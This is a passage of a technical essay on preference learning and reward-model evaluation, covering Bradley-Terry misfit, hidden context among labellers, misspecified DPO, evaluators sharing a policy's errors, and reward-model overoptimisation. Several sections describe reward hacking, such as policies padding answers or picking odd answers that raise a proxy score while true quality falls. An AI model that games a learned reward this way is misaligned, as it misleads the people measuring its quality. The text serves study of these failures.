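A reader can check both fits by counting wins. When the likelihood is at its maximum, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its observed number, because otherwise changing that answer's score would raise the likelihood. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 55.0 + 55.0 = 110.0 times, and the fit predicts 47.2 + 62.8 = 110.0. B wins 45.0 + 73.1 = 118.1 times, and the fit predicts 52.8 + 65.3 = 118.1. In 1,000 comparisons split 80/10/10, A wins about 495 and B about 433, which also match the predictions.

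When the three pairs are compared equally often, B ranks first because it beats C by a wide margin. The model can fit that margin only by giving B a high score, and the narrow majority for A over B is too small to offset it. As the share of comparisons between A and B grows, a wrong prediction for that pair adds more to the loss. If the remaining comparisons are split evenly between the other two pairs, the order reverses when A and B make up about 48% of the data, so a moderately uneven dataset can be enough to change the ranking.

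When regret counts only reward, the choice of reference reverses the ranking of a policy that always gives A and one that always gives B. Under the equal-shares reference, the always-A policy has a regret of 0.11 and the always-B policy has none. Under the 80/10/10 reference, the always-A policy has none and the always-B policy has a regret of 0.15. An evaluator with only one of these references would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

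Whether A or B is better depends on the criterion. A would win a majority vote against either rival, but B wins more often against a randomly chosen rival, 59% of the time to A's 55%. If the criterion is a true quality that labellers perceive imperfectly, choosing between A and B requires knowing how the labellers' errors arise.

Xing, whose paper contains a general form of this example, describes one possibility. The true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, but labellers examine some pairs better than others, and each pair's log-odds equal its true reward gap multiplied by the attention it receives. The multipliers are 0.2 for A and B, 0.1 for A and C, and 1.0 for B and C. Perhaps A and C are long technical answers that look alike, and the error in C is hard to find beside A. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the equal-shares fit ranks B, the second-best answer,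 first. It still ranks B first when all three log-odds are doubled.

Other explanations fit the same labels. Xing proves that if attention and default habits, such as preferring a familiar format, can vary freely from pair to pair, then any set of true rewards is compatible with any set of choice probabilities. A near-even split may therefore occur despite a large difference in quality, however many labels there are.

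An evaluator can stop the sampling from determining the weights by giving every pair the same weight. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does this, defining its scores as the least-squares projection of the log-odds. In the example, the scores are 0.53 for A, 0.67 for B and 0 for C, however often each pair appears. Computing them requires an estimate of the log-odds for every pair, including rare ones. Equal weighting makes references from different datasets comparable, but it also commits the evaluator to ranking B first, and the labels can't justify that choice of criterion.

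With language models, the pairs often come from the starting policy, so the answers it gives most often dominate the fit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in two groups, which the starting policy gives 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. When labellers compare answers across the two groups, their log-odds favour the first group on average, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives that group the lower average reward. An evaluator using that reference to check whether training had encouraged some trait could get the direction of the change wrong.

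These cases are constructed. To test how badly the model fits real votes, Xing used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for one. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. In simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true, sampling noise alone produced 2.5% on average and exceeded 3.5% only one time in 20. It is therefore unlikely that any set of scores generated these votes (p = 0.008).

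The misfit was small, however. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits of predictive information per comparison, or perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for noise, compared with about 0.019 bits in the three-answer example with equal shares. Errors of the size found in Chatbot Arena would mostly reorder models whose scores were already close. The evidence of misfit also weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). These votes rank whole models, averaged over many prompts and voters, so the misfit could be larger or smaller for a fitted reference, which has to rank individual answers to one prompt.

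### Differences between people that the labels hide

A preference model can fit the votes perfectly and still give the wrong ranking. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 5 from B and nothing from A. If each person votes for the answer that benefits them, A gets 60% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry fit reproduces this split exactly by scoring A higher than B by log(60/40), or about 0.41, even though B has the higher average benefit (0.4 × 5 = 2.0, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A).

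If the true reward is average benefit, a policy that always gives A has a measured regret of 0 and a true regret of 1.4, all of it in the error terms of the bound derived earlier. No test of accuracy on held-out votes can reveal the problem, because the reference correctly predicts that A will win 60% of new votes. In a second population, where everyone gains 1 from their favourite, the votes would also split 60 to 40, but A would be better on average, by 0.6 to 0.4. The two populations produce identical labels, so nothing computed from the labels can distinguish them. The error in the three-answer example is easier to detect, because A would win 55% of new comparisons with B, while the equal-shares fit predicts 47%.

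Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the labeller's identity, the criterion they were applying or a passing mood. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from its users' preferences. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which saves most users a little time but greatly harms the poorer ones.

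They also showed that when every pair is equally common and each answer has its own score, the fit combines such people's preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average chance of beating the others. The fit makes each answer's predicted wins equal its observed wins, and answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by total observed wins. That is why B came first in the three-answer example with equal shares. Under the 80/10/10 split, the rule no longer applied because the pairs were not equally common.

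Borda count depends on where an answer stands in each person's ranking, not on how much the person gains from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect of this in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is always worth its own number. An option a of 0.8 or more is worth either 2a or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its average value is still a. The learned scores followed the Borda count rather than the average value. The option numbered 1 has the highest average value, but under their definition its Borda count is 0.55, the same as that of an option worth 0.45.

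Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Under mild conditions, the fit still orders answers by average value if the context adds independent noise with the same distribution to the value of every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit can misorder answers even when, in every pair, most people prefer the answer with the higher average value. They also prove that no deterministic learning method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings can do better because least-squares regression on people's true values converges to the average, but in practice this requires people to use the rating scale in the same way.

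People's hesitation carries information about how much they care, but it can correct the fitted ranking only while they remain unsure. Suppose each person in the 60:40 example chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. Those who gain 1 from A choose it 73% of the time, while those who gain 5 from B almost never choose A. A's share falls to 44%, and the fit correctly ranks B first. If all the gains are multiplied by three, the first group chooses A 95% of the time, A's share rises to 57%, and the fit ranks A first again, although B's average benefit is still more than three times as large as A's.

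*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) analyses populations of this kind by measuring distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the learned policy. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the distortion of DPO and of reinforcement learning on a fitted reward is at least roughly proportional to how decisively each person chooses. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on how the comparison pairs are sampled. Nash learning doesn't fit a score, but looks for a policy that is preferred at least half the time against any other policy. It has about half the distortion of the unpenalised methods, and this guarantee holds however the pairs are sampled. These worst-case results don't show how large the loss is in an ordinary dataset.

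Chance can create the same mismatch without any difference between people. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) includes a synthetic test of robot rankings with three policies. Policy A completes the task 30% of the time and policy B 70% of the time, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. Policy C always earns a partial score of 0.8 or 0.9. Each comparison favors the policy with the higher score. B beats C in 70% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, although B's average score is 0.70 and C's is 0.85. More data made the procedure more confident in the wrong order. With 1,000 comparisons and bootstrap error bars, one variant gave a wrong ranking in five of six runs and no firm ranking in the other. Badithela and colleagues recommend ranking robots directly by score when scores exist, but most language tasks have none.

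Some effects of hidden context appear in real preference data. Anthropic's dialogue dataset combines comparisons in which people judged helpfulness with others in which they judged harmlessness, and a standard reward model's input doesn't include which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted one reward model to each half and one to both. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

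| Data used for the fit | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model does fairly well on helpfulness, but it would reward the harmful answer to a quarter of these prompts. To detect such mixtures, the same researchers fitted a distribution of values to each answer instead of a single score. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in value on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. This approach needs many answers linked by comparisons. With only the two answers in the 60:40 example, countless combinations of average and spread would reproduce the votes.

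### DPO with a restricted policy class

DPO also projects the real preferences onto the rewards that its policy can express. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so it can express only some rewards, whereas the standard derivation assumes that the policy can take any probabilities. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the expressible reward whose implied preferences have the smallest KL divergence from the real ones, weighted by the number of comparisons of each pair. DPO makes this projection even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and labels are unlimited.

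In their example, three answers have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the starting policy gives each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ. Raising it multiplies the weight of the middle answer by e^θ, divides the weight of the best answer by the same factor, and leaves the worst answer's weight unchanged. The policy therefore can't make the middle answer more likely relative to the worst without making the best answer less likely. If most comparisons are between the middle and worst answers, DPO raises θ, which makes the best answer less likely. The next table gives the results for β = 1.

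| Comparisons in the data | Chance of best, middle and worst answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Almost all middle against worst | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | 0.48, 0.21, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Almost all best against middle | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 2.20 |

Every label in the second row comes from the true reward, but training still lowers the policy's average reward. Gopalan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on an accurately learned reward could not do this, even with the same restricted policy. Reinforcement learning would use the reward to decide how to change θ, while DPO fits θ to match the reward on whichever pairs are common.

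A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and a large language model can express far more rewards. To test whether the restriction matters in practice, Gopalan and colleagues added an adjustable term for each training answer, which lets the fit match preferences that the policy alone can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and measured how often it scored the better of two answers higher on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Relative to the starting model, accuracy rose by 32% with the extra terms and by 14% with ordinary DPO. The larger gain with the extra terms agrees with the theory, but these terms also change how training proceeds, so removing the misspecification may not account for the whole difference.

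## How shared assumptions hide a policy's errors

An evaluator who scores a DPO policy with a Bradley-Terry reference is comparing two fits of the same model. If that model misdescribes how people choose, both fits will usually be wrong in the same way, and the policy will score well for sharing the reference's error. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model has the same advantage if the reward model and the reference make the same assumptions.

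### More labels and the same mistake

Suppose a team fits a reward r̂₁ to n comparisons and trains the policy π̂₁ that is optimal for it. An evaluator collects another n comparisons, with new prompts and new labellers from the same population, and fits r̂₂, whose optimal policy is π̂₂. The team and the evaluator use the same reward family and the same comparison distribution. As n grows, both fits approach the same limit, the KL projection of people's choices onto that family. Write r† for this limit and π† for its optimal policy. By the identity between regret and divergence,

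$$\underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_1\,\|\,\hat\pi_2)}_{\text{measured regret}} \to 0, \qquad \underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_1\,\|\,\pi^{\ast})}_{\text{true regret}} \to \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\dagger}\,\|\,\pi^{\ast}).$$

The second limit is zero only if, for each prompt, r† differs from the true reward by the same amount on every response. Otherwise it is positive, and more labels of the same kind will not reduce it.

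In the earlier population, 60% of people gain 1 from answer A and 40% gain 5 from answer B. If β is 1 and the starting policy gives each answer half the time, the fitted policy gives A as often as labellers chose it, about 60% of the time, while the policy that is optimal for average benefit gives A only 20% of the time. In large samples, the measured regret averages about 1/n.

| Labels in each fit | Average measured regret | Average true regret |
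|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.39 |

The error bars shrink along with the measured regret, because bootstrap samples of a large dataset give nearly identical fits. An evaluator with 10,000 labels would therefore report a smaller regret, with more confidence, than one with 100, although the policy is no better. The same thing happens with Xing's three answers under equal shares, where a policy that always gives the second-best answer has no measured regret but a true regret of one point.

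The argument holds only if all of its conditions are met. If the policy's training data paired the answers differently from the evaluator's, the two fits can approach different limits, which keeps the measured regret above zero. The evaluator can then tell that the model is wrong, but not which fit is closer to the truth. Measured regret also stays positive if the training algorithm fails to find the best policy for its own reward. It is therefore a sound measure of poor optimisation and small-sample noise, but it can't detect an error in the model that both sides use.

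Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove a similar result for decisions such as setting prices or assigning treatments. Analysts in these fields fit a model of outcomes, choose the actions it predicts will do best, and then often estimate the benefit with a model of the same kind. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome rises linearly with treatment size to a peak, then drops to zero at the maximum size. If the peak is at 99% of the maximum and the outcome there is 1, a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data with treatments assigned at random, has a mean squared error of only 0.003. The line predicts an outcome of 0.995 at the maximum, so the analyst chooses the maximum and gets zero. A second analyst who fitted a line to a separate unlimited dataset would get the same line, which would appear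 to confirm the prediction.

They also simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations. A refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the place separately, so no reassignment within the locations' capacities could raise overall employment. Evaluation with fitted models still gave estimated gains of about 60%. Studies of real refugee placement had used this method and reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce a large and stable estimated gain when there is none. It doesn't show that the gains reported in the real studies were false, and one of the teams has since produced estimates that don't depend on a fitted model.

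Studies often evaluate a decision under the same modelling assumptions used to choose it. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that optimised a decision with an estimated model and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the evaluation used the same model family as the optimisation, and in 35 it used the same fitted model. Only four fitted the evaluation model to separate data.

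### When the errors are only partly shared

Two real reward models seldom make identical errors, so a more useful calculation lets the correlation between their errors vary. Let R be the true reward of an answer, R + e₁ its training reward and R + e₂ its score under the reference. Assume that R, e₁ and e₂ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and that the errors are independent of R but may be correlated with each other. The policy draws N answers independently and returns the one with the highest training reward (best-of-N sampling).

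For jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, the expected value of one given another is a straight line through the origin. Its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the variable whose value is known. The covariance of R with the training reward is Var R, because e₁ is independent of R. The covariance of the reference score with the training reward is Var R + Cov(e₁, e₂). If the chosen answer has training reward t, then

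$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid t] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,R}{\mathrm{Var}\,R + \mathrm{Var}\,e_1}\;t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R+e_2 \mid t] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,R + \mathrm{Cov}(e_1,e_2)}{\mathrm{Var}\,R + \mathrm{Var}\,e_1}\;t.$$

The first expression is the true gain over a randomly drawn answer, and the second is the gain the evaluator reports. If all three variances are 1 and N is 16, the training reward has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the chosen answer's training reward averages 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.50. The first slope is 1/2, so the true gain is 1.25. The next table gives the reported gain for different correlations between the errors, along with the regret relative to the best of the same 16 answers.

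| Correlation of errors | True gain | Reported gain | True regret | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 0.52 | 0 |

The policy is the same in every row, but the reported gain doubles from the first row to the last. With independent errors, the reported gain is right and the measured regret is too high, because noise inflates the highest score the reference gives among the 16 answers. As the correlation rises, measured regret falls, matching the true value at a correlation of about 0.59 and reaching zero when the errors are identical. A plausible regret figure may therefore result from two biases that happen to cancel.

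The reported gain equals the true gain multiplied by 1 + Cov(e₁, e₂)/Var R. This factor doesn't depend on N, the number of answers the policy chooses from, so the absolute overstatement grows with the true gain as N increases. With identical errors and 1,000 answers instead of 16, the true gain is 2.29 and the reported gain is 4.58.

The variance of e₂ doesn't appear in either slope. If the reference's error variance were 4 instead of 1 but its errors were independent of the training reward's, the reported gain would still average 1.25, although the evaluator would need more prompts to measure it precisely. For estimating a gain, a less accurate reference with independent errors is better than a more accurate one that shares the policy's errors. This isn't true for regret, which an evaluator using the noisier reference would estimate at 2.70.

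An evaluator can't tell how much error the training reward and the reference share by comparing their scores. Suppose each has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. The reported gain from picking the best of 16 answers is then 1.25. If all of the covariance comes from true reward, the true gain is also 1.25. If half of it is shared error, the true gain is 0.62, and if all of it is, the true gain is zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general version for any number of judges. An analyst can take any quantity that varies from answer to answer, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any score. The analyst therefore can't detect an error common to all the judges from their scores or disagreements without outside evidence or further assumptions. Averaging more judges reduces their individual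 errors but not the common one.

The Gaussian model's slope for the true gain follows from an analysis in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which treats the learned reward as the true reward plus independent noise. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same ratio to relate a reward model's accuracy to regret. The Gaussian model is a simplification in which the true reward always rises with the training reward. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not always show such a rise, so independent noise can't be the whole explanation. Afrin and Shihab assume only that the errors' tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. They show that the judges that chose an answer then overstate its score, on average, by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of log N, apart from any constant offset for the prompt.

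Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, derived a similar formula for product tests at Netflix. The company wants to increase a long-term measure such as retention, but often picks the winning version of a product by a faster measure such as engagement. If the same users supply both measures, chance differences between the groups affect both the choice of winner and the estimate of its benefit. The simple estimate of the benefit therefore includes the covariance of the noise in the two measures as well as that of the true effects. In their simulations, this estimate could rank a bad measure above a good one, and adding more experiments of the same size made it more precise without removing the error.

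One remedy is to choose the winner with some of the users and measure its benefit with the rest. On 123 past tests, one decision rule looked far better than another when the same users were used for both steps, but the two looked about equal when the users were split. Splitting works here because the noise comes from which users happened to be in each group. Splitting preference labels likewise removes the part of Cov(e₁, e₂) that comes from sampling noise, but not the part that comes from a wrong assumption, because that assumption affects both halves.

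### What a policy and a reference can share

A training reward and a reference can have several ingredients in common, and each one hides a different kind of error.

| Shared ingredient | Error that the evaluation misses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Mistaken verdicts that both fits absorbed | Several labellers misread one question and chose the wrong answer |
| Features | Differences in quality that the features leave out | Real and invented citations get the same score |
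| Response model | Choices that don't follow the assumed link to scores | Labellers split evenly on two long answers because they skimmed both |
| Pretraining | Associations that the base model brought to both fits | Confident wording raises the score of a false statement |
| Prompts | Bad answers to requests missing from both datasets | The policy fails on legal questions, and neither dataset has any |
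| Annotators | Tastes and blind spots of one group of people | Labellers who can't program prefer tidy code that doesn't run |

Separate labels are the easiest of these to obtain, but they remove only the chance mistakes in the first row. If every labeller misreads the question for the same reason, new labels repeat the error. Two reward models can also share the other ingredients even when their datasets have no comparisons in common. Shared pretraining is easy to overlook because models with different labels and owners may still start from the same language model. Where the labels give little guidance, both reward models keep much of what the language model supplied. A later section covers measurements on real models that show how large the resulting overlap can be.

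Regularisation can also produce a shared error, even if the model family contains the truth. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which an outcome depends on a personal trait with strength b, and a treatment has no effect. Nearly everyone in the data received the treatment, so the trait is almost indistinguishable from the trait multiplied by treatment. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, splits the trait's effect equally between these two terms. The best policy under the fitted model therefore treats only people with a positive trait value, and the model predicts a benefit of about 0.2b where none exists. Fits to independent samples split the effect in the same way, so a second model also predicts this false benefit.

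Preference data could easily have the same problem. If thorough answers are nearly always longer than careless ones, a penalised fit will give some of the credit for thoroughness to length. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers, and a reference fitted with the same penalty will also score the padded answers higher. Enough comparisons between long careless answers and short thorough ones would correct both fits, but only if the features represent thoroughness, so that the model family contains the right weights.

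### The inverse crime

Applied mathematicians call a closely related fault the "inverse crime". An inverse problem involves inferring a hidden cause from its measurable effects, such as an object's shape from the waves it scatters. To test a method, researchers often invent an object, compute the measurements it would produce, and check whether the method recovers it. Wirgin (2004) recounts in *The inverse crime* that the mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress used the phrase for computing the synthetic measurements with the same model that the method inverts. They warned that such a test makes the inversion trivial, and that the program generating the data should have no connection to the one under test.

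Medical imaging gives an example of this remedy. Electrical impedance tomography estimates conductivity inside the body from voltages at the skin, using software that divides the body into a mesh of small cells. If researchers use the same mesh to simulate the voltages and to reconstruct the conductivity, both steps share the errors caused by dividing the body into cells, so those errors don't appear in the result. In *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, Lionheart recommends generating the data with an independent model or, at the very least, a much finer mesh that does not simply subdivide the original cells. The simulated noise should also be realistic. Badly placed electrodes produce errors that are correlated across measurements, but many simulations add independent noise to each one. He also recommends blind trials, so that researchers can't adjust the method until it gives the answer they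 know to be right.

By this definition, Mukherjee and colleagues commit the inverse crime in their simulations, because every competing method fits the kind of model that generated the rankings. An independent generator might simulate people who have different tastes and examine some pairs more carefully than others, and it might score answers by qualities that the learners' features omit. Adding features while keeping the Plackett-Luce formula would, like refining the mesh, test one assumption and leave the others in place.

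Evaluating a policy against a fitted reference risks the crime even if people supplied every label, because the evaluator's own model determines the scores. Wirgin sees no risk with real data, because nobody knows the rule by which nature produced them, but that reasoning applies to fitting a model to real measurements. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (Siahkoohi and Alemohammad, 2026) describes a case of this kind with real measurements. In seismic and medical imaging, true images are scarce, so researchers train a model of plausible images on the output of an older reconstruction method. Where the instrument gives no information, the older method filled the gap with its own assumption, and the new model learns that assumption as if it were data.

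When an imaging model is wrong about something its instrument can't detect, new measurements from the same instrument provably can't expose the error, because two subjects that differ only in that respect produce the same data. A standard calibration check doesn't help, since it tests only whether the model is consistent with itself. However, a handful of subjects whose true images are known is enough to construct intervals with the stated coverage. Similarly, a reference fitted to labels from an older reward model can't distinguish responses by any quality that the older model didn't take into account.

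The true answer can even score worse against a reference than a fitted one. Astronomers infer the shapes of asteroids from changes in their brightness, and spacecraft have since photographed a few of them up close. Kaasalainen and Ďurech (2020), in *Asteroid models from generalised projections*, report that the accurate shapes from spacecraft reproduce the observed brightness less well than the shapes fitted to it. They attribute this mainly to errors in the data and in the assumptions about how the surface scatters light, which the fitted shape can compensate for. Likewise, a policy that is optimal under the true reward can have positive measured regret, while a policy that shares the reference's errors has none.

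### What same-model tests are good for

Testing a program on labels generated by its own assumptions is defensible because a program that can't recover a reward from those labels is unlikely to do better with labels from people. Lionheart calls this kind of test a natural first step and treats failure as a way to find faults in the program. A preference researcher can pick some weights, simulate choices from them and check that the fitted weights approach the chosen ones as the labels accumulate. If they don't, either the code is faulty or the comparisons can't determine the weights.

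Such a test also isolates sampling error. With real labels, regret may come from too few comparisons, a wrong response model, missing features or poor optimisation, and an experimenter can't easily tell these apart. When the model is true by construction and the optimisation is exact, all of the regret comes from the limited sample. The experimenter can then measure how quickly regret falls as labels are added and estimate how many a method needs in the best case.

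Wirgin adds that inverting data with the right model isn't always trivial. In his example, a wave hits a flat mirror head-on, and the task is to find the mirror's position from a single measurement of the reflection. The same exact formula generates and inverts the data, yet infinitely many equally spaced positions fit perfectly. The test therefore shows that one measurement can't locate the mirror, and the formula shows that measurements at two or more frequencies can. Preference data has the same problem when labellers never compare one group of answers with another. If each answer has its own free score, the gap between the groups is undetermined, and a noise-free same-model simulation will show this.

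He also objects to the remedy. In one of his examples, the data come from a quadratic formula but the method assumes a straight line. The relative error of the estimate is then the ratio of the quadratic coefficient to the linear one, multiplied by the true value. With a ratio of 0.2 and a true value of 0.5, the estimate is 10% off even with perfect data. He concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should choose a method connected to the process that produced the data. This is good advice when that process is known, but when it isn't, mismatched assumptions will cause errors in use, and a test that excludes those errors will overestimate how well the method performs. The generator still has to be realistic, because failure on labels that no population of people would produce is weak evidence against a method.

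Some learned methods can also be defended on the grounds that they never use the program that generated their data. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) generated its training examples and test data with the same program, but denied committing an inverse crime because its solver learned only from the examples. The same defence could apply to a preference learner that is trained on simulated labels and makes no assumption about the response model. It could not apply to a learner that fits the Bradley-Terry formula to Bradley-Terry labels, because that learner has the generator's formula built in.

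### When a ranking of methods survives

The most common defence of a same-model test is that it may overstate every method's performance but will still rank the methods correctly. Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015) argued this in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks* when they compared ways of training networks to sharpen images. They blurred the training and test images with the same process, then checked the ranking by widening the blur in the test images from 3 pixels to 5. They measured similarity to the original image on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

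| Training loss | Similarity, original blur | Similarity, wider blur |
|---|---|---|
| Their mixed loss | 0.9829 | 0.9752 |
| Absolute error | 0.9826 | 0.9744 |
| Squared error | 0.9816 | 0.9748 |

They took this to confirm that the relationship between the losses holds. The mixed loss stayed first, but the other two changed places even though the change to the generator was mild.

In the Gaussian model, each method's reported gain is its true gain multiplied by 1 + Cov(e₁, e₂)/Var R. If every method's errors have the same covariance with the reference's errors, this factor is the same for all methods and the ranking is correct. Otherwise, a worse method can rank higher because its errors resemble the reference's. For example, suppose the true reward and the reference's error both have a variance of 1, and each method picks the best of 16 answers. Method A's error has a variance of 1 and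 no correlation with the reference's error, so its true and reported gains are both 1.25. Method B's error has a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the reference's error, so its true gain is 1.02 but its reported gain is 1.74.

*In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) reports that, in simulations of medical treatment effects, fitted references tended to favour candidates that used the same type of model. No one can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so researchers sometimes fit a second estimator, the reference, to separate data and select the candidate that agrees with it best. Of the ten candidates in the simulations, five used linear regression and five used boosted decision trees. When a linear reference missed the best candidate, it tended to select another linear one, and tree-based references tended to select tree-based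 candidates. Fitting the reference to separate data did not prevent this bias. The bias was weaker when the selection criterion combined fitted quantities with each patient's recorded outcome instead of relying on a fitted effect alone.

However, a method that matches the test more closely can score worse than one that matches it less closely if its optimisation goes badly. In image experiments by Zhao and colleagues, networks trained to reduce absolute error ended with a lower squared error than networks trained to reduce squared error, apparently because the latter had settled in a poor local minimum.

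In preference learning, a same-model ranking is most trustworthy when the methods differ only in ways unrelated to the reference's assumptions, such as which comparisons they send to labellers. Even then, the ranking applies only to labellers whose choices follow the model. It is least trustworthy when one method uses the Bradley-Terry model and the other was designed to avoid it, because a Bradley-Terry reference will penalise the second method wherever it corrects the model's mistakes.

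## Using a large reward model in place of human labellers

Labels simulated from a weighted sum of features can test a rule for choosing comparisons, but they can't show what happens when a language model trains for a long time against a learned reward. Showing that requires a scorer that can grade any text the model writes. People can grade the text, but the effects are small and experimenters have to measure a policy many times during training, so human labels soon cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human labellers with a fixed reward model. They called it the gold reward model and defined the true reward as its score. Many later experiments follow their design.

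### The gold-model design

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, where OpenAI had trained it on contractors' comparisons. The starting policy, a GPT-3 model after supervised training, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored them. The team recorded the answer with the higher score as the winner, however narrow the margin, so the labels contained no noise. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% for testing.

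They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000. These are called proxies because each one replaces the gold model while the policy is learning. The proxy's score is the training reward, and the gold score is not used in the optimisation.

The team optimised against each proxy in two ways. In the first, PPO adjusted the policy's parameters, usually with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the second, best-of-n sampling, they left the policy unchanged and used the proxy to pick one of its n answers. The gold model then scored the results of both methods, and the team plotted its scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n this divergence depends only on n:

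$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10.

Because rewards have no natural zero, the team shifted every reward model so that the starting policy's answers had an average score of zero, and set the variance of the gold scores to one. Noise-free labels distort a proxy's scale because narrow and wide wins get the same label, so the team rescaled each proxy to match win probabilities computed from the gold scores.

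### How gold scores rise and fall

As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They described the gold score R with one formula for each method, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

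The values of α and β come from the data and differ between the two methods. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. It can't be right for very small changes to the policy, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

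Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, so with these values best-of-n would never get that far in practice. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

The team chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The formula for reinforcement learning had no comparable test, because they chose it after seeing the full curves. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, although these grew roughly in proportion to d.

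The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. The next table shows some of the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters picked for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Number of answers to pick from | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
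| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten gave the usual solution. Increasing the number of answers to a hundred gave one with a much higher proxy score, but the gold model scored it below the starting policy's average.

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and began to decline later, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting policy. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the team warn that this may depend on their training settings.

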